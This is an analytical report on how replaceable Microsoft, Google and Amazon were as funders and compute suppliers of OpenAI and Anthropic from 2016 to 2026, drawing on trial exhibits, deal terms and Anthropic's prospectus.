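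Nadella also had reasons to exaggerate. Musk had accused Microsoft of helping to loot a charity, and Microsoft would look better if it had rescued a charity that nobody else would help. Microsoft also had to explain its profits. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion of investment, and Nadella answered that the investments had "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That return is easier to present as a fair reward if Microsoft had few rivals.

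Altman had a similar interest in money having been scarce, because that would strengthen his argument that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, which Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The emails from 2018 and 2019 are therefore better evidence than either man's testimony. They mention interested companies but no rival offer of $1 billion except Musk's, so they support the narrower version of Nadella's claim.

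The claim would damage Microsoft's defence even if it were mistaken. If Nadella sincerely thought in 2019 that nobody else would invest, he could not also have thought that refusing would make no difference.

### The rounds of 2021 and 2023

In February 2021, while OpenAI was negotiating its next investment from Microsoft, Altman told Microsoft's team that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March 2021 and did not disclose it until January 2023. Altman does not sound like he had several willing investors, although he may have been flattering Microsoft and keeping other conversations to himself.

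The 2019 contract had also made Microsoft harder to replace by giving it exclusivity over OpenAI's cloud computing. Amazon or Google could not have taken over as supplier unless Microsoft released OpenAI. Another investor could have offered cash, but OpenAI would still have had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft. Microsoft later gave up this exclusivity, but in 2021 it could not fairly have cited other cloud providers as replacements, because its own contract excluded them.

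By April 2022, Nadella was considering a much larger investment in OpenAI. In an internal email, he compared Microsoft to IBM, which had chosen the young Microsoft to supply software for its personal computers and then saw it become the more powerful company. He did not want OpenAI to do the same to Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating that summer, before ChatGPT was released.

In the same year, OpenAI had a revenue target of $100 million. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that people inside the company cited this goal more than any other. She also wrote that Altman had told employees the target came from Nadella and Scott, who said OpenAI had to reach it to justify the next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI then expanded its sales team and its business for corporate customers.

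Murati's notes are the best evidence in the records that Microsoft's funding pushed OpenAI towards selling products, but they are second-hand. They record Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said, and Altman may have found it useful to blame an investor if he wanted his staff to work harder. He had also volunteered a year earlier to make money for Microsoft quickly.

Another funder might have applied the same pressure. In January 2018 Karpathy had warned Musk that if OpenAI became a for-profit company, investors might push it "in the wrong directions". Ordinary venture capitalists would also have wanted revenue. Donors were the main alternative without that pressure, but they could not provide enough money. The target therefore supports the charge that commercial funding made OpenAI hurry, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft made it hurry more than another investor would have.

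A text exchange from January 2023 is even weaker evidence. Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and when Altman asked for his preference, he said "sooner is best". Altman had already planned to start by the end of the month because the free service was overloaded. OpenAI launched the paid version on 1 February.

Microsoft had probably become easier to replace as a source of money by the time it invested the $10 billion that January. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch on 30 November 2022, and even before the launch, press reports had put OpenAI's value at nearly $20 billion. Microsoft started negotiating before it knew how successful ChatGPT would be, but it knew when it signed. The case that other investors could have taken its place is therefore stronger if judged from the date of signing than from the start of talks.

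Microsoft's computing power would have been harder to replace. Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. It needed more machines immediately, and its contract required them to come from Microsoft. A new investor with $10 billion could not have supplied them within a few weeks, even if the contract had allowed it.

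The terms also suggest OpenAI lacked an equally good alternative. Microsoft's $92 billion target was about seven times its investment, and it would rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Microsoft also got exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its engineers inside the lab. Nadella said the return could as easily have been zero, and any investor facing that risk has reason to ask for a high price. Still, OpenAI would probably have resisted these terms more strongly if another company had been offering the same money and machines.

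Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm. If the other partners still accounted for about $176 million, Microsoft must have put in about $8.6 billion by then, so the figure must date from after the 2023 deal. It suggests that OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, but it doesn't show whether others would have paid instead, since Microsoft's large payments may have left OpenAI with little need to ask anyone else.

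### Gaps in the record

The exhibits are a biased sample of what happened. GeekWire noted that the documents released in January 2026 were a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims. OpenAI published its own selection in 2024 to support its side. The public copies also lack Zander's estimate of what the Dota deal would cost and much of Scott's 2019 email.

The jury had to consider whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so neither side needed to find out what Amazon or Google would have offered in 2019. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that donors would have paid, while OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to show that the money was hard to find. Neither side had much reason to argue that another large cloud company would have invested in Microsoft's place, the possibility that matters most for the replaceability defence.

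No rival term sheet from 2019 seems to be public, and there may never have been one. The lack of a public one is some evidence that Microsoft had no close competitor, because Altman would have had good reason to mention a rival offer to Microsoft, and the case made much of their correspondence public. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had searched the files of Amazon, Google and the other companies that were interested in 2018.

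### How replaceable Microsoft was at each date

The grades in the table are rough judgements of each decision on the four dimensions of replacement. The ones for 2019 and 2021 are the least certain.

| Microsoft's decision | Another backer? | How soon? | How much? | On what terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016: supplied cheap computing | Very likely, Amazon | At once | About five sixths | Similar |
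| 2017: refused to supply about $300 million of computing | Yes, Google | Within seven months | Unknown, but enough to continue | Unknown |
| 2019: invested $1 billion | Possible | Probably a year or more | Probably much less | Unclear, perhaps without exclusivity |
| 2021: invested up to $2 billion | Possible | Months for money, longer for computing | Perhaps part | Azure exclusivity in the way |
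| 2023: invested $10 billion | Likely for money, unlikely for computing | Months for money, longer for computing | Perhaps most of the money | Probably better for OpenAI |

The estimate that replacing Microsoft in 2019 would have taken a year or more is based on how slowly OpenAI's earlier fundraising went. Several large companies were interested in March 2018, but 16 months later Microsoft was the only one known to have invested. If Microsoft had refused, OpenAI might have found a replacement faster, because it would have been more desperate and GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019, had given investors something new to look at. The search might also have taken longer, because other companies would have wondered why Microsoft had said no.

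Microsoft's replaceability defence is therefore strongest for the 2016 discount, which was worth the least to OpenAI, and weakest for the 2019 investment, which paid for the machine that trained GPT-3 and gave Microsoft the exclusivity that kept other clouds out in 2021 and 2023. A written offer of close to $1 billion from Amazon or Google, dated before July 2019, would change the grade for the 2019 investment more than any testimony could.

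## What happened when OpenAI could use other suppliers, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over OpenAI in stages, and other companies took on much of the new business. This is the closest OpenAI's history comes to a large test of whether Microsoft could be replaced. It supports the claim that Microsoft was replaceable in 2025, when new suppliers signed up within months and some delivered almost at once. It is much weaker evidence about 2019, because the 2025 suppliers were dealing with a company that had already released ChatGPT.

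### How Microsoft gave up its exclusivity

OpenAI first went beyond Azure in June 2024, when it agreed to use data centres run by Oracle, an American software and cloud company. Microsoft was a party to the deal, which the three companies presented as an extension of Azure. Oracle was helping Microsoft supply OpenAI more than it was competing with Microsoft.

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The same day, Microsoft said its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity would become a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now seek other suppliers, but Microsoft would have the first chance to provide the capacity. Microsoft also agreed in advance to let OpenAI build some capacity, mainly for research and training.

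If the right of first refusal worked as Microsoft described it, Microsoft declined or waived its claim to every contract for new capacity that OpenAI signed with another supplier in the next nine months, including those with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. But Microsoft was refusing only as a supplier. It remained a large investor and took a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other clouds. Refusing any involvement with OpenAI would have hurt the lab far more.

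In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose and ordinary shares. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also kept Azure's exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. According to Glenn K. Lockwood's summary of the terms, that exclusivity was to last until 2032 or until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. By June 2026 Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25%, according to its annual report, partly because new investors had put money into OpenAI.

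The API became a problem in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said their partnership had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could buy computing from any supplier, but Azure would still run every "stateless" API call, even if the customer came through Amazon. A stateless call is one the system answers without any memory of earlier calls. Windows Central mentions reports that in March Microsoft considered legal action over the Amazon deal. In April, according to Index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the lab's reach among business customers.

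The current terms date from 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft is still its "primary cloud partner", and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

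Other companies could therefore replace Microsoft as a supplier of computing more than a year before they could fully replace it as a seller of OpenAI's models. In the meantime, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept rival sellers out, as it had kept rival cloud providers out in 2021.

### How quickly the new suppliers delivered

The sums below come from Capacity, a trade publication about data centres; AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a newsletter's ledger of compute contracts; and PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. The signing dates are the dates the companies announced the deals, except Google's, which comes from press reports. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras design chips.

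| Supplier | Signed | Sum, in billions of dollars | Capacity arrived or due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, with Microsoft | June 2024 | Undisclosed | First machines in Texas, June 2025 |
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | 22.4 | Contracts run to 2029, first delivery undisclosed |
| Google | About May 2025 | Undisclosed | In use by July 2025 |
| Oracle, for Stargate | July 2025 | 300 | Payments of 60 a year from 2027 to 2031 |
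| Nvidia | September 2025, letter of intent | 100 | First gigawatt due in late 2026 |
| AMD | October 2025 | 90 | First gigawatt due in late 2026 |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 350 | Due from late 2026 to 2029 |
| Amazon | November 2025, extended February 2026 | 138 | Some at once, all of the first 38 due by the end of 2026 |
| Cerebras | From January 2026 | About 20 | In stages to 2028 |

How quickly OpenAI got computing power from new suppliers depended on whether the machines already existed. Amazon and Google had working data centres with some room in them, and OpenAI was using both within about two months of signing. New buildings took much longer. Construction at Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, started around June 2024, and Oracle delivered the first machines a year later. The campus was still only "nearly complete" in November 2026, according to *Oracle Says Its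 OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028, more than three years after Oracle signed the $300 billion contract, another Oracle site will have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022).

Even after a contract is signed, the data centre still has to be paid for and built. Investors spent weeks in the autumn of 2026 asking how Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier, would pay for its part of the work. Oracle raised another $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt, and then, 16 months after signing, declared the contract fully funded. Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle called any media reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong".

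It is also unclear how firmly these contracts bind OpenAI. PitchBook says the commitments "do not flex downward". AIStockWire, which leaves out the deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts and could find no cancellation terms for $688 billion of that. AIStockWire's caution seems better founded. PitchBook's list adds up to $1.25 trillion, but OpenAI has told investors to expect about $600 billion of infrastructure spending by 2030, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI IPO turns compute procurement into a market test*. Some of the contracts run past 2030, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. The Nvidia figure is especially uncertain, because the letter of intent was about Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

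These contracts are good evidence that suppliers wanted OpenAI's business, but weaker evidence of how much computing they could have provided in Microsoft's place. OpenAI was still looking for more computing in August 2026, when it leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

### How much of the spending still goes to Microsoft

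OpenAI's accounts for 2025, the first year it could choose among suppliers, leaked in June 2026. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and paid $17.2 billion of it to Microsoft, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| OpenAI's costs in 2025, in billions of dollars | Total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
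| Cost of revenue, mainly running models for customers | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |

Most spending on compute probably falls in the top two rows. In those rows, OpenAI paid about $10 billion to everyone other than Microsoft, and that sum also covered its researchers' pay, so all the other compute suppliers together probably received well under $10 billion. Microsoft's $16.6 billion probably includes its share of OpenAI's revenue, which would be about $2.6 billion at the reported rate of 20%. That leaves about $14 billion, so Microsoft was still supplying more of OpenAI's compute than everyone else combined.

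Microsoft's sales to OpenAI have kept growing. Its annual report gives revenue of $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter. In the next quarter, that revenue was $10 billion. Microsoft's share of future business is smaller, though. It holds 34% of the contracts in AIStockWire's ledger, against 41% for Oracle and 19% for Amazon.

OpenAI thus used its freedom to add suppliers while keeping Microsoft. It may have done so because nobody could have replaced Microsoft at short notice, or because Azure suited it well enough and it wanted more computing from every source. Either explanation weakens the claim that Microsoft's computing was easy to replace in 2025, since a lab that is already buying from everyone has no spare supplier to turn to.

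Microsoft did not cut its AI spending when OpenAI took business elsewhere. Its servers, network equipment and software had cost $215.9 billion by June 2026, up from $132.8 billion a year earlier. Oracle and CoreWeave were building for OpenAI while Microsoft built for itself, OpenAI and its other customers. When a supplier in a growing market provides less to one customer but keeps building, its replacement may add to the total amount built.

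### Money was easier to find than machines

Investors other than Microsoft came forward even before the exclusivity ended. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, which Microsoft joined. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead another round of up to $40 billion. According to AESOP Academy (2026), the round that included Amazon's $50 billion closed in March 2026 at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Microsoft has committed a total of $13 billion since 2019, about a tenth of that round.

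Amazon can therefore make a fairly good case that its cash was replaceable. Without Amazon, the round would still have raised $72 billion, enough to cover more than three years of losses at OpenAI's 2025 rate of $20.9 billion. Losses will not stay at that rate, since OpenAI must start paying Oracle $60 billion a year in 2027, but OpenAI would have had many months to find another investor. Amazon also promised two gigawatts of computing on its own chips in the same deal, and that would have been much harder to match.

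### Why the suppliers of 2025 say little about 2019

Suppliers were eager to sell to OpenAI in 2025 partly because Microsoft's early money had helped it build ChatGPT, so their interest, like that of later investors, is weak evidence of who else would have funded the lab in 2019. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, which gave suppliers a reason to think it could pay its bills. Oracle and CoreWeave were also selling computing to a customer that had money, while Microsoft in 2019 was funding one that had very little.

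Microsoft's own behaviour is a useful comparison because the same company judged the same lab at different times. In January 2018, its chief technology officer doubted that OpenAI's goodwill was worth a discount on computing. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft prepared to hire them all at a cost of roughly $25 billion. GeekWire quotes Nadella's testimony that the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition". The largest of many changes in those six years was that OpenAI had built ChatGPT.

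The later deals should change an estimate for 2019 very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone who knows only the court records puts the chance that another company would have replaced Microsoft in 2019 at 30%. The 2025 deals should raise that estimate only if they were more likely in a world where a replacement existed than in one where it didn't. But in both worlds Microsoft invested, OpenAI built ChatGPT, and suppliers saw the same famous customer. If the chance that suppliers would rush to make deals with OpenAI was 95% in the world with a replacement and 90% in the world without one, the estimate rises from 30% to 31%.

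The later deals may make Microsoft's position worse. If its $1 billion investment in 2019 helped to create the product that attracted the $122 billion, some of that later money is part of the investment's counterfactual impact, though not all of it, since SoftBank and Nvidia would no doubt have put much of their money into other AI companies.

### Would Google's progress have drawn the money anyway?

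Defenders of Microsoft can reply that the wave of investment had causes other than ChatGPT. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, five months before Microsoft invested, so any company could see that larger models trained on more text worked better. Microsoft invested largely because it feared Google's lead, and Amazon, which also competed with Google, could have reached the same conclusion. On this view, large models would have attracted a great deal of capital in the early 2020s whatever Microsoft did, and OpenAI, as one of the best labs outside Google, would have received some of it.

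This reply has merit, since language models were unlikely to stay a minor research subject for long with so many people working on them. But it doesn't account well for the timing. In May 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a conversational model about the size of GPT-3, but did not open it to the public, and no rush of investment like the one in 2023 followed. Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT. Evidence that large models worked was therefore available for years, but the large sums arrived only after a product had made it obvious. Some investors had understood this earlier, since OpenAI was worth nearly $20 billion before ChatGPT, but by then it had already built GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines.

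The reply is also about a slightly different question. Fear of Google might have led another company to spend heavily on its own laboratory, as Gates wanted Microsoft to do. Such spending could weaken the charge that Microsoft sped up the race, but it does not show that another company would have funded OpenAI in Microsoft's place.

Google's LaMDA came a year after GPT-3, so Microsoft's money may have brought models of that kind forward by roughly a year. The gap could be larger if GPT-3 spurred Google on, or smaller if OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere in 2020. The effect on public chatbots is harder to estimate but probably greater, because Google had such a model and chose not to release it.

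Microsoft can still use the defence for its later decisions. By October 2025 it could see that Oracle had signed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI and that CoreWeave and Google were already suppliers. It had good reason to think that if it did not sell OpenAI another $250 billion of computing, others would eventually supply much of it. The other suppliers' record at Abilene suggests that the first of the new capacity would have taken about a year to arrive, and the rest considerably longer.

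## Company filings on Anthropic's alternatives, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic never depended on one cloud company as much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Google and Amazon both made large commitments to Anthropic in 2023 and rented it machines, and Microsoft joined them in late 2025. Each of the three can name a rival that was funding Anthropic at about the same time, so the replaceability defence should be stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

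In 2026, Anthropic could have replaced the money it got from Google and Amazon. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 and amended twice in November, describes a company with much more cash than the two had ever given it. Compute was harder to replace. Anthropic found a large new supplier within months, but it paid far more for the machines and could lose them on 90 days' notice. In 2023, Google and Amazon were the most likely replacements for each other, but both were already funding Anthropic, so neither was simply a backup.

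### The first backers and FTX

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first investors were wealthy individuals, several of whom worried about the risks of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round that May. Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the 2017 grant to OpenAI, also took part, but no hyperscaler did.

In April 2022 Anthropic raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's 86% share of the round was almost the same as Microsoft's share of the capital in OpenAI's partnership in 2019. FTX may have been the hardest of Anthropic's backers to replace, because it invested before ChatGPT existed, when nobody else had given Anthropic anything close to that amount.

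FTX, Anthropic's largest backer, went bankrupt in November 2022. Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested but lost an investor that might have put in more. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Google, a far richer company, had invested about $300 million in late 2022 for roughly 10% of Anthropic.

This is a poor test of replaceability, though. FTX had already paid Anthropic before it went bankrupt, so Google's investment did not replace lost money. ChatGPT also came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and made every AI lab more attractive to investors.

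### Google and Amazon in 2023

In May 2023 the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round in Anthropic, which Google joined. In September Amazon promised up to $4 billion and paid $1.25 billion of it at once. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's chips. About a month later, Google promised up to $2 billion more.

When Amazon signed, it could see that Google already owned part of Anthropic and rented it computing power. Google's October promise shows that it was willing to invest at least half as much as Amazon, even after Amazon had signed. If Amazon had refused, Google might have invested more.

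Google might also have paid less if Amazon had stayed out. It may have made its promise partly to avoid losing an important customer to Amazon, and Amazon's backing may also have reassured it that Anthropic would survive.

Google's defence has a similar weakness. If Google had refused in October, Anthropic would still have had Amazon's $4 billion, but it would have had that money anyway. Amazon or another investor would have had to provide another $2 billion to replace Google's. Amazon was willing to invest more, and put in a further $4 billion in November 2024, but that was a year later.

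Financial investors, who supply only money, could have covered part of the gap. Spark's round and a later one of about $750 million led by Menlo Ventures came to $1.2 billion, a fifth of what Amazon and Google promised that autumn. They might have invested more if Anthropic had needed it, but nobody had tested them on that scale.

Inflection AI, then about a year old, raised $1.3 billion without Google or Amazon in June 2023. The money came from Microsoft, Nvidia and several billionaires, and Inflection used the neocloud CoreWeave for its chips. Anthropic could perhaps have done the same, but some of the money would still have come from a hyperscaler. Inflection also lasted only nine more months as an independent frontier lab before Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

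Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon's 2023 and 2024 loans to Anthropic convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 when it went public. The low conversion prices are only weak evidence that Anthropic lacked other offers, because it was a much smaller and riskier company when Amazon made the loans.

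### The attempt to make Google sell its stake

In August 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. That November the Justice Department proposed remedies that could have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it later dropped the attempt. By early 2025 Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic for about 10% of the company, according to Nover's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI*.

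In a February 2025 filing quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its market value and hurt its ability to "remain competitive in the tight race at the AI frontier". It also told the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage.

In March, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments (Godoy, 2025, *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case*). It asked instead that Google notify antitrust officials before making further AI investments. According to Verdict, the department made the change to avoid unintended consequences for the AI sector.

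Anthropic had reason to call Google irreplaceable, because it was defending an investor and wanted more of Google's money and computing. The Justice Department had no such interest and said that evidence gathered for the case had changed its mind. That gives Anthropic's claim some independent support, although the department was worried about AI investment in general and did not find that Google was irreplaceable.

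Other investors were ready to invest in Anthropic. In early March 2025, days before the Justice Department dropped its proposal that Google be made to sell its AI investments, Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion round led by Lightspeed, a venture capital firm. That was more than Google had invested in Anthropic in total. The round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, which made a 10% stake worth about $6 billion.

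Judging by these figures, a forced sale could also have done harm. The buyers of Google's shares in Anthropic would have paid Google, not Anthropic, and after spending $6 billion they would have had less to put into Anthropic's next round. Forced sellers also usually get a poor price.

FTX's administrators sold its shares, about 8% of Anthropic, for roughly $1.3 billion in 2024 without obvious damage to the company, whose valuation more than tripled between early 2024 and March 2025. A forced sale of Google's stake would have been much larger, and Google, unlike FTX, was still a supplier. The sale might have made Google less willing to provide computing on good terms, which could have hurt Anthropic more than losing a shareholder.

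### Money in 2025 and 2026

From 2025, financial investors supplied most of Anthropic's new money. The table draws on AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* for the rounds from September 2025 to April 2026, and on AlgeriaTech for the names of the firms that led the May round.

| Date | Main backers | Sum, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lightspeed | 3.5 |
| September 2025 | ICONIQ, an investment firm | 13 |
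| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to 15 |
| February 2026 | Coatue and GIC, Singapore's state investment fund | 30, including part of Microsoft's and Nvidia's money |
| March and April 2026 | Google and Amazon | 15, with more on conditions |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | 65 |
| November 2026 | Public investors | 81.3 |
| November 2026 | Google, Nvidia and five other suppliers | 26 |

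Financial investors led Anthropic funding rounds worth about $111 billion between March 2025 and May 2026, before the stock-market listing. Google and Amazon put in about $40 billion over the whole period. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion two months after a $13 billion round and three months before a $30 billion round, so its cash was easy to replace too.

Anthropic had also spent little of what it raised. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the total raised at $141 billion and the cash on hand at $131 billion. Google and Amazon had supplied about $41 billion before the listing. Without that money, Anthropic would still have had about $90 billion.

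Anthropic had $70.7 billion in compute commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At that rate, $90 billion would last about 15 months even if Anthropic had no revenue, and it took in $17 billion in the third quarter.

As with OpenAI, the later money is weak evidence about whether the early investments were replaceable.

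The listing is the best evidence that Google's latest cash was replaceable. Google bought $10 billion of shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price the shares above its planned range of $70 to $78 and sell more of them than planned. If Google had not bought, Anthropic could probably have sold most or all of those shares to other investors.

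*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic paid its banks about 56 cents for each share sold to the public but nothing on the shares sold to suppliers. On Google's 120 million shares, that saved Anthropic about $68 million, less than 1% of what Google paid. Public buyers might also have paid slightly less per share if Anthropic had offered them more shares.

### The conditions on Google's and Amazon's money

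Some of the money that Google and Amazon promised in 2026 depends on Anthropic's growth. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) sets out the terms. The agreement Google signed in March let Anthropic ask for up to $20 billion more by December 2030, depending on Anthropic's revenue and on certain agreements with other compute suppliers. Google's $10 billion share purchase at the listing cut that maximum to about $10 billion. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

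*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published. This makes it hard to tell how demanding the targets are. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past.

These terms support the charge that funders gave labs a reason to hurry. Public shareholders also want growth, but they cannot withhold money they have already paid. A financial investor in Google's or Amazon's place might have put less pressure on Anthropic. But the pressure was probably weak in 2026, since a company with $131 billion in the bank does not urgently need another $5 billion.

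The contracts also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. Amazon chose not to waive its cap when Anthropic went public, so most of its remaining loans did not become shares. It still ended up with 14.6% of the shares issued, because it also held preferred shares that converted at the listing. Converting every loan would have given it 23.6%.

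The limits apply only to ownership, so when a conversion would take either company over its limit, the money stays in Anthropic as an interest-free loan. By contrast, the chip company Broadcom charges 9% a year on the loans it offers Anthropic, which can be used only to rent Broadcom's equipment. Amazon instead gets its return from the right to convert its loans into shares. Before the listing, Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion on these loans, and the shares Amazon could claim for them were worth about $153 billion at the listing price. Many investors would have lent on those terms if they had known how well Anthropic would do.

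### What Anthropic has promised its compute suppliers

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies tend to list every risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this sentence alone is weak evidence. The contracts are better evidence because they commit Anthropic to paying for compute.

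| Supplier | Sum, in billions of dollars | Runs until | How either side can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least 110 | April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | As with Google and Amazon, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
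| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom, equipment leases | 125.2 | Five-year leases | Undisclosed |

The October filing put Google's minimum at about $114.5 billion, and the first amendment raised it to $121.3 billion. The final prospectus raised Microsoft's minimum to $47.2 billion and extended the contract by a month. Anthropic owes all three companies their minimums whether or not it uses the machines.

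*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers came to $276.2 billion at the time of the first amendment. That was less than a third of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments. At first sight, this suggests that Anthropic could get most of its computing elsewhere.

Much of that other computing is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that about $213.8 billion of the commitments can be canceled or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money or the buildings. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Two of the suppliers are the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale. A $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its site, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs.

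Some of the alternatives to Google's data centres also use Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, so Anthropic could replace the data centres more easily than it could replace Google altogether. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing from Google and other suppliers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were also arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

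Anthropic is trying to depend less on the hyperscalers. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in data centres that other companies run solely for its use. One reason it gives in its prospectus is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and may "prioritize their own compute needs".

### The SpaceX contracts

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the best evidence that a lab could quickly replace the computing capacity it gets from a hyperscaler. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX began delivering capacity that month.

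Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. By October it had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity arrived, which it expected in December. Its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon, spread evenly over their contracts, together come to about $28 billion a year. SpaceX does not necessarily supply more machines than Google and Amazon, because Anthropic may spend more than those minimums and long contracts buy more computing per dollar.

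SpaceX could act this fast because it had already built the data centres, partly for its own AI model, Grok. OpenAI's fastest new suppliers also had working machines to offer. Anthropic was lucky that a rival had capacity to sell. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic as having "scrambled" for computing after unexpected demand for its products.

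In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure. It told investors that this quickly available computing cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under its long contracts. SpaceX probably supplied most of it. SpaceX earned about $5 billion from one unnamed customer in the same quarter, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer was Anthropic.

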